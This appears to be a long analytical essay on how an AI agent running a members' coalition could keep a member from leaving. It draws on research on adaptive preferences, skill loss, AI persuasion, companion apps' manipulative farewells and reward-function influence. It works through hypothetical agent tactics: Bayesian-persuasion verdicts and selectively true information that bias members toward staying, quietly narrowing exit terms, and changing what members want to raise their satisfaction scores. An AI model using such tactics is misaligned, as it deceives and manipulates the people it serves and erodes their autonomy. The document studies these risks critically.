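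This finding may not apply directly to Ines. If it did, her contentment would count for more in the coalition's favor, because ten years with an open exit should have made her less content than a member without one. But the students could hardly forget their option, since the print lay in a drawer nearby and somebody was going to phone about it. Ines's option is a clause in an agreement she signed at thirty-four. If she hasn't thought about it for years, she may be closer to the students whose print had gone to England. How far an exit keeps people critical probably depends on how often they consider using it, and an agent that selects what they read could influence that.

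The result also provides an awkward argument for abolishing the right to leave. If members would be happier without it and would not miss it once it was gone, an agent that cared only about their satisfaction might remove it for their own good. Gilbert and Ebert did not draw that conclusion, and noted that being able to change one's mind is valuable when the consequences are unclear and a mistake could be dreadful, as with a job, a home or a marriage. Joining a coalition seems more like these choices than like choosing a poster.

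Marriage also shows why the satisfaction of those who stay is hard to interpret. Gilbert and Ebert cite the psychologist David Myers's observation that the average satisfaction of married Americans fell for 25 years, even though easier divorce should have raised it by letting the unhappiest couples leave. Myers suggested that the possibility of divorce might be one reason for the decline. In a coalition with a working exit, unhappy members would also leave, which would raise the average satisfaction of the rest without making anyone happier, while the remaining members would be more alert to what was wrong.

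### When people resist instead

People sometimes respond to a restriction by wanting the forbidden thing more, which Elster called counteradaptive and psychologists call reactance. In a 1960s experiment, participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. In one large historical case, the Soviet Union refused exit visas to its Jewish citizens, and many of them formed dissident groups and attacked the whole system, not only the emigration policy.

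Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that whether people rationalize a restriction or react against it depends on how absolute it is, meaning how complete, certain and permanent. They noticed that studies of rationalization had mostly used things that had already happened or definitely would, while studies of reactance had mostly used restrictions that people could get around. For example, someone who can't have a record as a gift can still buy it.

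In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that this would definitely happen. A third read that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told that the change was certain favoured it more than the control group did, and students told that it was only likely opposed it more. The second difference was only marginally significant across all the students. Both differences were clear among students who drove often, and neither appeared among those who rarely drove.

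The second experiment was larger, with 258 residents of the United States, and the restriction was a ban on using a phone while driving. It came closer to measuring an adaptive preference, because the researchers asked how important it was to people to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind being unable to, rather than what they thought of the ban. People who read that a ban in their own country was certain cared less about the freedom they were going to lose, while those who read that it was probable cared more, even when the chance of officials voting it down was described as quite small. Neither reaction appeared when the text was about a ban in India, which makes it hard to argue that participants had just taken the certainty of a ban as a sign that experts agreed on it.

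Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the fox and the grapes. The participants lost interest in something because they were sure they would lose it, and a small doubt was enough to reverse the effect. The researchers warned that the full explanation is probably more complicated, since some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, even when the restriction is certain. Their example was a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on. They also suspected that how absolute a restriction seems may matter much more than how absolute it is. Either point could apply to the Soviet dissidents, who may have found the policy too unjust to excuse or may have thought that pressure could change it.

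### An exit that narrows without an announcement

Suppose the coalition never abolishes Ines's right to leave, but the notice period grows from thirty days to sixty and then to ninety. Her share starts to take a year to pay out. The agent she would get on leaving falls further behind the merged agent, and the restorers she used to know outside retire one after another. The merged agent would be responsible for only some of these changes. None of the experiments tested a slow change like this, so what follows is an extrapolation.

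An open proposal to end the right to leave would probably meet resistance. Members would hear about it before it took effect, and some would expect to be able to stop it. Laurin and colleagues found that people value a freedom more under that condition. The gradual version has no such period, because Ines learns of the ninety-day notice period only after it has taken effect.

She may also not see the change as a restriction. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy with something else. If a longer notice period came with the true explanation that it gives the agent time to put a departing member's records in order, a busy restorer might read that and approve.

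If the infrequent drivers are any guide, most members would have no particular reaction to limits on leaving. Like a student who rarely drives, a member with no plans to leave has little reason to defend the freedom and nothing to come to terms with when it shrinks. Any right that people rarely need, but need badly when they do, has this weakness. Most members are not thinking about leaving while objecting might still work, and those who later want to leave find the terms already changed.

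In the emigration experiments, people thought better of their country after reading that it would be hard to leave. If Ines doesn't know that leaving the coalition has become harder, she has nothing to rationalize, so the hidden change wouldn't make her fonder of it. Keeping quiet would mainly prevent resistance. Any fondness would come later, when she realised that leaving had become impractical and believed this wouldn't change.

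Secrecy could also backfire. If Ines discovered that the exit had shrunk and that a court might restore it, the restriction would no longer seem absolute, and she might want to leave more than ever. Writing during uprisings in the Middle East, Laurin and colleagues similarly suggested that citizens may rationalize what a regime does while it seems permanent, then turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. But two experiments about traffic rules are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and it would be a mistake to rely on this happening.

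### How firm is this research?

Other researchers using larger samples have failed to reproduce many social psychology findings from this period, so it matters how well the underlying theory has held up. Much of that theory comes from Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who can't leave may reduce dissonance by deciding that she likes it where she is. But someone who could leave and doesn't can't blame anyone else for that, which might also push her to decide that she likes it. Gilbert and Ebert admitted that dissonance theory could explain a difference in either direction.

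Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested how free choice affects opinion change, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students wrote arguments for a policy that they would normally oppose, such as higher tuition fees at their own university. The experimenter told some of them to begin and reminded others that whether to write was completely up to them. According to cognitive dissonance theory, students who feel free should shift their opinion further towards what they wrote, because they have no other excuse for having written it.

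Students who were reminded that they could refuse did feel freer to do so, but their opinions afterwards were almost the same as those of students who had simply received instructions. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The experiment was a replication of a 1983 study, which had ten people in each group and found a difference of 2.40 standard deviations.

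Students who argued for the unwelcome policy, whether or not they chose to, ended up less opposed to it than students who wrote about something neutral. The difference between those who chose to argue for it and the neutral writers was 0.26 standard deviations. The students who argued for the policy may have partly persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. For Ines, this suggests that living as a member and explaining it to her sister could make her more favourable to membership. It doesn't support the idea that being free to leave would make her more favourable still.

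Critics pointed out that the students who received plain instructions also felt moderately free, with ratings near the middle of the scale. Students today read consent forms that stress their freedom to stop, so the contrast between the groups may have been too weak. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accepted that this was possible in their reply, *When Replication Fails*. But they found nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory even though the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer. They did not claim to disprove cognitive dissonance, since they tested only one of the standard ways of producing it. Their list of about a hundred earlier experiments of this type still gives reason for caution, because most had fewer than 25 people per group and none had a plan registered in advance.

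There is better evidence for another effect: choosing something makes people like it more. In the traditional experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as proof for fifty years that choices change preferences, but the experiment has a statistical flaw. Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that many researchers were still ignoring it.

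The flaw can appear when someone slightly prefers one painting to another but, because ratings are imprecise, gives both a 6 on the first round. Asked to choose, she takes the one she prefers. On the second round her ratings may come closer to her real opinion, say 7 and 5. Her preference never changed, and her choice only showed what it already was, but the wider gap between her ratings makes it look as though choosing changed it. One way to check is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing, because any widening of the gap in that group can't come from the choice.

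Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had corrected for the possibility that choices only reflect existing preferences. They still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, and no evidence that unpublished studies with null results explained it. So choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat, at least as people report them.

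Having chosen an option may matter less for what people do later. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large preregistered experiment with real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse. Since people prefer more money, the researchers could in effect decide at random who took the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery, where the better option wasn't obvious. Those who had taken the target the first time were no more likely to choose it than those who had turned it down.

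The two results don't strictly conflict. The lottery experiment isolated the act of choosing by making the first choice obvious, whereas the older kind of experiment gives people a choice between options that each have advantages. Ines's decision to join was of the second kind, since she gave up choosing her own commissions in return for help with everything else. Signing the agreement may therefore have made her a little fonder of membership from the start, but this alone seems unlikely to keep her a member for ten years.

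Critics of system justification theory, the view that people are motivated to see their own social system as fair, argue that people who defend a system are often just following their own interests or those of their group. This objection applies less to the emigration experiments, because the women who read the two texts should have had similar interests on average. With only 28 women, though, the two groups could easily have differed by chance, and any estimate of the effect is unreliable.

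The studies most directly about exits are among the smallest, and the large replication tested a different part of the theory. It is reasonable to think that some people come to value an option less when they are certain of losing it. The best evidence is the 2012 phone experiment, which measured questionnaire answers on a single occasion. It would be rash to assume that the effect is large or that it keeps growing while the exit stays closed.

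### Skills lost through reliance on AI

Ines may also no longer want to leave because she has lost skills. The evidence on skill loss comes from people who use actual AI systems, and *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects much of it. The most direct example is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several medical centres. After several months of routinely using AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, at a significantly lower rate than before in examinations without it.

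In an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who had relied on a language model remembered less of what they had written and continued to perform worse when they later wrote unaided. Older research on navigation found that people who had used GPS more over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. A follow-up after three years found a similar pattern.

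Margondai and colleagues call this pattern "convergent rather than conclusive", which seems right. The colonoscopy study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same centres during those months. A poor sense of direction may lead people to use GPS more. Each study also concerns a single skill, whereas leaving a coalition would require several, such as finding customers, quoting prices and keeping accounts.

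An old objection is that people had similar fears about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing, calculators and search engines. People lost some skills and gained others, and few would want to go back. Margondai and colleagues reply that calculators took over only arithmetic, while AI systems can take over judgment. They add that calculators didn't adapt to their owners or come from companies that profited from longer use. Their reply has some force in the case of a merged agent, which would handle most of a member's affairs and know her well. But it only gives reasons to expect a larger effect and doesn't show that there is one.

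People generally relearn skills much faster than they first learned them, and Margondai and colleagues expect the same of skills that have faded through reliance on AI. But relearning takes time, and a person may need the skill at once. Ines has thirty days' notice, which may be enough to move her money and records but is probably not enough to relearn how to run a business. She would therefore be at her least capable in the first months outside. If she foresees this, she has a sensible reason to stay even though the coalition would pay for her exit.

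Some designs slow the loss, at least within a single session. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people think about a problem before or while they see the AI's recommendation. People then relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they found these interfaces more effortful and liked them less. Nobody has yet shown that such exercises prevent skills from fading over years. If members dislike the exercises, an agent that follows their stated preferences will tend to drop them. Ines, for example, might well vote to end the exercise of quoting her own prices every spring to stay in practice.

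### Preference inversion

Margondai and colleagues predict from their model that reliance on AI can end in "preference inversion", a state in which a person experiences her dependence as a preference rather than a deficit. They have not observed this state. It requires three conditions to hold together: the person prefers to go on delegating, she can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and she discounts or denies the loss.

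These conditions are meant to separate preference inversion from sensible delegation. Someone who hires an accountant but could still do her own books is delegating sensibly. So is someone who knows she has forgotten how and thinks the help was worth losing the skill. Ines meets the condition about preferring to delegate, since she likes having the agent find her work. Her sister could find out whether Ines can still find customers and quote a price by asking her to try. If Ines failed but insisted that she could do it if she wanted to, she would meet all three conditions.

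Suppose instead that she fails, says she has lost the knack, and adds that she doesn't mind because running a business was never the part she enjoyed. This is harder to classify, because she admits the loss but someone might accuse her of discounting it. To judge whether she gives it too little weight, we would need to know roughly how much it deserves, and Ines and her younger self disagree about that. A test can expose denial of a loss, but whether someone is discounting it is partly a judgment of value, and the model doesn't specify whose judgment should count.

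Preference inversion overlaps with adaptive preference but isn't identical to it. A person who meets all three conditions may favour delegation because it is pleasant, and misjudge her abilities because she hasn't used them for years. Proof that she can no longer quote a price might then change her mind, as accurate information would for someone who was misinformed. If she lost interest in independence because she sensed that she could no longer manage it, her preference is also adaptive, and a test of her skills would probably not revive her interest.

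In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) offer a conjecture about why someone in Ines's position might not notice the loss. As a person and an AI system that adapts to her influence each other over many exchanges, her thinking slowly moves away from where it would otherwise have been, which they call drift. She keeps exploring some alternatives while others drop out of consideration, and she becomes more confident without learning anything new. Because each step is small and the exchanges go smoothly, nothing prompts her to check.

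They also expect drift to spread to people who don't use the system, through conversation and advice. If Ines talks every week with her sister, who never joined, the sister's idea of a normal working life may have moved too. That would make it harder for her to judge how much Ines has changed, though she seems the obvious person to ask. Like preference inversion, this part of the framework is a hypothesis for future research.

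Margondai and colleagues specified what would count against their model. It predicts a threshold: unaided performance should hold up fairly well for a time and then drop sharply, and people should become much more reluctant to do without the AI at around the same point. Most people would instead expect an unused skill to fade gradually, by about the same amount with each further year of delegation. To test the model, researchers would follow people with and without AI assistance over a long period and regularly make them work unaided. If performance fell in a straight line throughout, the threshold idea would be wrong.

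The test has to measure individuals, because averages can hide a threshold. Suppose that each of the coalition's twenty thousand members suddenly loses the ability to work alone, some in their third year and others in their ninth. A yearly report on members' average skill would then show only a gradual decline. Ines could have passed her own threshold in a year when the average barely moved.

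## How selected information can keep a member from leaving

An agent can mislead Ines without telling her anything false. Suppose that over one winter it shows her an article about independent restorers who wait months to be paid, a neighbour's account of doing her own taxes, and photographs from the members' summer party. All of it is true, but the agent leaves out the three restorers two streets away and the members who had a bad year. Such selection can mislead even a perfectly rational person who knows how and why the agent chooses what to show.

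### A reporting rule that keeps Ines

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict only if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must by law report everything he finds. By designing the investigation well, he gets a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

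The same numbers work for Ines's case. Suppose the merged agent does better when members stay. Ines thinks it 70% likely that leaving would be better for her, and she will leave unless that chance falls to 50%. The agent commits to reviewing her situation and telling her either "stay" or "leave". When staying is better for her, it always says "stay". When leaving is better, it says "leave" four times in seven and "stay" otherwise.

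Imagine 100 members in Ines's position, of whom 70 would be better off leaving and 30 better off staying. The agent says "stay" to all of the 30 and to three sevenths of the 70, which is another 30. So a member who hears "stay" knows that she is one of 60, half of whom should leave. In symbols, the chance that leaving is better, given that she hears "stay", is

(0.7 × 3/7) / (0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

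That is just low enough for her to stay. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided person does what the sender prefers.) The other 40 members hear "leave", can be certain that leaving is better, and go.

| What Ines learns | How often she stays | How often she chooses rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The whole truth | 30% | 100% |
| The agent's verdict | 60% | 70% |

The verdict is informative, and Ines is not foolish to follow it, but she gains nothing from it. Without it, she would be wrong 30% of the time, always by leaving when she should stay; with it, she is still wrong 30% of the time, but always by staying when she should leave, which suits the agent.

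It can't say "stay" any more often than this when leaving is better, because the word would then no longer bring her doubts down to 50%, and she would leave. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the only constraint on a rational listener's beliefs is that they must average out to what she believed at the start. Here she puts the chance that leaving is better at 50% in 60% of cases and at 100% in the other 40%, which averages to 70%.

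Instead of telling a member to stay when she would be better off leaving, which looks like a lie, the agent could convey the same information in a true sentence. It could compare members' income and hours with what they would have outside, and ignore who chooses the work. This comparison would miss the members whose main reason to leave is to choose their own commissions. If they were three sevenths of those who should leave, the agent could truthfully tell all 60 that its comparison had found no case for leaving.

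The model also suggests that an agent would treat settled members differently, by telling them nothing about life outside. At forty-four, Ines might think it only 30% likely that leaving is better. She would then stay without hearing anything, so news about life outside could lead her to leave but couldn't make her any more likely to stay.

### If the assumptions fail

In the example, Ines knows the rule, the agent is bound by it, and nobody else tells her anything relevant. Any of these assumptions might fail in a real coalition, which could leave a member better or worse off.

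If she doesn't know the rule, she may assume the verdict is honest. The agent could then say "stay" every time, and she would always stay. She would be right 30% of the time instead of 70%. Knowing the rule protects her, because she can ignore a verdict that isn't worth following. This seems the most realistic way for the model to fail, since members would see what the agent shows them but not how it decides what to show.

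If nothing binds the agent, it will be tempted to say "stay" even when it finds that leaving is better. A member who expects this learns nothing from that advice and leaves, as she would have done without it. So the agent benefits from being bound. People usually propose fixed methods and outside audits to protect members. These offer some protection, but they would also make a slanted review more persuasive.

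Outside information helps Ines a great deal. After hearing "stay" she is evenly balanced, so almost any bad news will persuade her to leave. Her sister might independently bring her news that is twice as likely to turn up if leaving is better than if staying is. That news would raise the chance that leaving is better from 50% to 67%. If the agent wanted Ines to stay even after hearing such news, it could say "stay" only three times in fourteen when leaving was better. Ines would then stay 45% of the time and choose rightly 85% of the time. The sister might improve the verdict without bringing any news, because the agent has to allow for the possibility that she will. This gives some support to the worry in Ines's note about seeing hardly anyone but members.

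### Misleading people with true statements

Real people don't calculate like this, but there is evidence that selected truths can mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with an AI model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers let the standard version of GPT-4o lie, it raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false.

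Some of the fall came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory once it had to stick to the facts. When it argued for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect. About 6% of its checkable claims were still false, down from 23% before the instruction. Costello and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), which studies how language models distort facts to serve a goal, cites older experiments in which people judged the same facts differently when the description or the order of the arguments changed.

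*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuaders who were free to lie rarely relied on misleading truths alone. They did so in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, presumably because lying is easier. But a coalition whose members could check its facts would have a reason not to lie, which these persuaders lacked. Judges in the study agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so a rule against misleading members would be harder to enforce than a rule against lying to them.

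Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After a second conversation in which the AI rebutted its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Selected information is harder to correct this way because it contains fewer false claims to rebut. Ines's sister could not point to a false sentence in ten years of reading, so she would have to know what was missing to correct it.

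### From a belief to a want

Kamenica and Gentzkow model how information changes a listener's beliefs, and they rule out any influence on what the listener cares about. Ines therefore ends up with a different estimate of whether leaving is better, but with the same wants. The step from a changed estimate to changed wants is conjecture, though there is some evidence for parts of it.

The effect could begin when the agent compares working lives for Ines, because it also chooses what to compare. If it always gives income, hours and company, but never how much of their work people chose, she will learn which life does better on those measures. She may also gradually stop thinking of choice as a way in which working lives differ. The first is a change in her factual beliefs, which accurate figures could correct. The second is closer to a change in what she cares about.

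The agent also leaves some options unmentioned. Ines can hardly long for a shared workshop if nobody has described one to her. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, come closest to testing this. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from it. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot also tried to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did.

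Warning people and labelling the sponsored books hardly helped, since 55.5% still chose one. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. So what an agent says about an option seems to matter much more than where it puts the option in a list. The experiment didn't test leaving an option out altogether, which is a stronger measure than listing it lower.

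Afterwards, people could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Roughly a third kept it, whether or not the chatbot had pushed them towards it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had actively tried to persuade, so most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning how they came to choose it. Choosing a cheap e-book matters far less than choosing a career, but this is a small example of a preference that persists after people learn what caused it.

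Ines would have had years to acquire other reasons for her preference. Suppose that at thirty-six she concludes from her reading that independence is mostly worry, which is a belief about what is valuable. Acting on it, she lets her old customers go, makes friends among the members and becomes very good at the kind of commission the agent assigns. By forty she has several reasons to stay that did not exist when she formed the belief. If her sister now proves that the reading was one-sided, Ines can agree and still want to stay, because she no longer wants to stay on account of what she read. People in the conspiracy experiments heard the correction straight away, before they had made choices based on what they had come to believe, which may be part of why it worked so well.

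### How persuasive is AI?

In a single conversation, AI now persuades better than the most skilled people researchers have tested against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

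The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped pick the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Debaters who returned after coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, still trailed it by 4.1 points.

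The gap vanished when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well for both humans and AI. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. This gives Ines reason to worry about truthful persuasion too, because a merged agent that knew the affairs of twenty thousand members could make an enormous number of true claims in favour of membership.

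In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. So AI persuasion can change what people do with real money, at least when the amounts are small.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

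An agent might also find it easier to weaken a member's wish to leave than to make her love membership. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated political views. The AI made people less confident in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. If this held outside politics, it would help an agent that wanted to keep Ines, because she leaves only when she is fairly sure that leaving is better. In the worked example, lowering her confidence from 70% to 50% is enough to keep her from leaving.

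### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people were paid to have a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something more like curation. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then had them use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

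Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that corresponds to about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The covert effect was too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero on this question alone.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations had offered many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive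 than a sustained argument. The covert group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The result is good evidence against one fear, that a company could change users' politics within a couple of months by adding a secret instruction to a popular chatbot. Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world.

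What it implies about ten years of curation depends on how much of the effect lasts. Ten years contain 65 periods of eight weeks. If each added a point and nothing faded, the total would be 65 points. If a fraction r of the accumulated effect survived from each period to the next, the total would instead level off at

1 / (1 − r)

points. Velez and colleagues didn't measure how long the covert effect lasted, but an earlier test on the same platform gives a hint. A chatbot that argued for the benefits of social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and about a third of this remained eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction. With r at one third, ten years of covert persuasion would come to about one and a half points, little more than the first eight weeks. If a seventh of each period's effect were permanent, on the other hand, the total would be about nine points.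 Weekly surveys during the experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was building up, but eight weeks is too short to rule out a small permanent part.

A merged agent would probably be more influential than the chatbot, which this arithmetic doesn't account for. The chatbot could influence participants only when a subject came up that most people rarely discuss, whereas nearly everything Ines does involves the coalition in some way. Participants also kept their other sources of news and went on living as before. The merged agent would choose much of what Ines read, as well as her work and, to some extent, the people she spent time with, so she could act on what it had led her to believe long before the effect faded. The researchers add that they kept their instruction restrained and didn't train the models to be persuasive.

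Ines may also be harder to influence than the people in the experiment. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and Ines presumably has firmer views about her own working life. She also has daily evidence about whether she enjoys it, which no selection of articles can remove. The experiment therefore makes it seem less likely that occasional slanted remarks could keep her in the coalition, but it provides little evidence about how much an agent could influence her if it also arranged the life she is judging.

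### What companion apps say to users who try to leave

Some AI products already try to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps and classified the companions' replies to the goodbye.

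Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Most often the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it said that the user's departure would hurt it, hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots do not inevitably behave this way.

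The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the companion simply said goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Every manipulative reply tested kept people longer than the plain goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite even when the companion was not.

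The companion apps' manipulative farewells delayed people by a minute or two but didn't change whether they wanted to go. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that such farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A coalition that pleaded with departing members would probably damage itself in the same way.

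The appeal to curiosity would be harder to object to. Ines has to give thirty days' notice, so her farewell would last a month. Because the coalition has twenty thousand members, the agent would nearly always have a real commission or invitation that she would like, and could truthfully tell her about it in the week she gave notice.

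## Why an agent that satisfies its members may gain by changing them

Unlike a company that earns money from long conversations, a merged agent might have no financial reason to delay a member's goodbye. But even if its only goal is to satisfy its members and it never lies to them, it could do better at that goal by changing what Ines wants. Her satisfaction depends on what she wants as well as what she gets, and the agent can affect both.

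### Modelling a person who can change

Developers usually train an AI system as though a person's preferences were fixed. They estimate a reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person would like it, and train the system to maximize the total score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what this training encourages when the system can also change the reward function. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she is truly satisfied.

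In their model, the world is in some state sₜ in each period t, and the person is in a cognitive state θₜ. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI takes an action aₜ, and then both states may change, with probabilities

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

A person in cognitive state θ gives the period the score R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). An action can therefore raise her score by improving her situation or by changing how she judges it. Ines may score the same year of assigned commissions quite differently at thirty-four and at forty-four, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score to use. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

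To say that the AI influenced her, we need something to compare with. The influence baseline is how her wants would have developed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define it with an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system does nothing. Another policy π influences her if it makes some paths of development more or less likely than they would have been:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

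An objective creates an incentive to influence Ines if every policy that is optimal under that objective changes what she wants relative to a baseline. The baseline allows for ordinary change, since her wants would have changed between thirty-four and forty-four in any case. The definition also covers changes the agent doesn't intend, such as when the best way to organise her work happens to change what she wants.

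It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a coalition. Ines might have kept her old delegate, had no AI agent at all, or had a merged agent that ran her affairs but did not interfere with her reading. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. For Ines, the old delegate seems the natural comparison because she gave it up by joining, although it would have influenced her too.

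### When changing Ines pays

Suppose the merged agent maximises the sum of the scores that Ines gives in each period, and that these scores are honest. (The numbers are invented.) Serving her as she is earns 6 a period, because she values the help but minds having her commissions assigned. If she stopped minding, the same service would earn 9. Changing her takes one period, during which she is unsettled and the agent earns 0. Over a horizon of H periods, the agent can expect

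6H if it leaves her as she is, and 9(H − 1) if it changes her.

Changing her earns more than leaving her alone when 9H − 9 is greater than 6H, that is, when H is greater than 3. Over two periods, changing her earns 9 instead of 12. Over three, the plans tie at 18, so leaving her alone is still among the best plans and there is no incentive in the sense just defined. Over four periods, changing her earns 27 instead of 24, and over ten it earns 81 instead of 60.

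Carroll and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, their Theorem 1, for a simple class of cases. The person has only two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and once the AI has changed her she can't change back. Write r̄ for the average score per period if a policy runs forever. Let s′ and θ′ be her situation and cognitive state just after the change, and let ρ stand for any policy that never changes her. If there is some policy π for which

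r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(ρ, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all such ρ and ε is some positive number, then maximising the sum of her scores creates an incentive to influence her once the horizon is long enough. For Ines the difference is 9 − 6 = 3.

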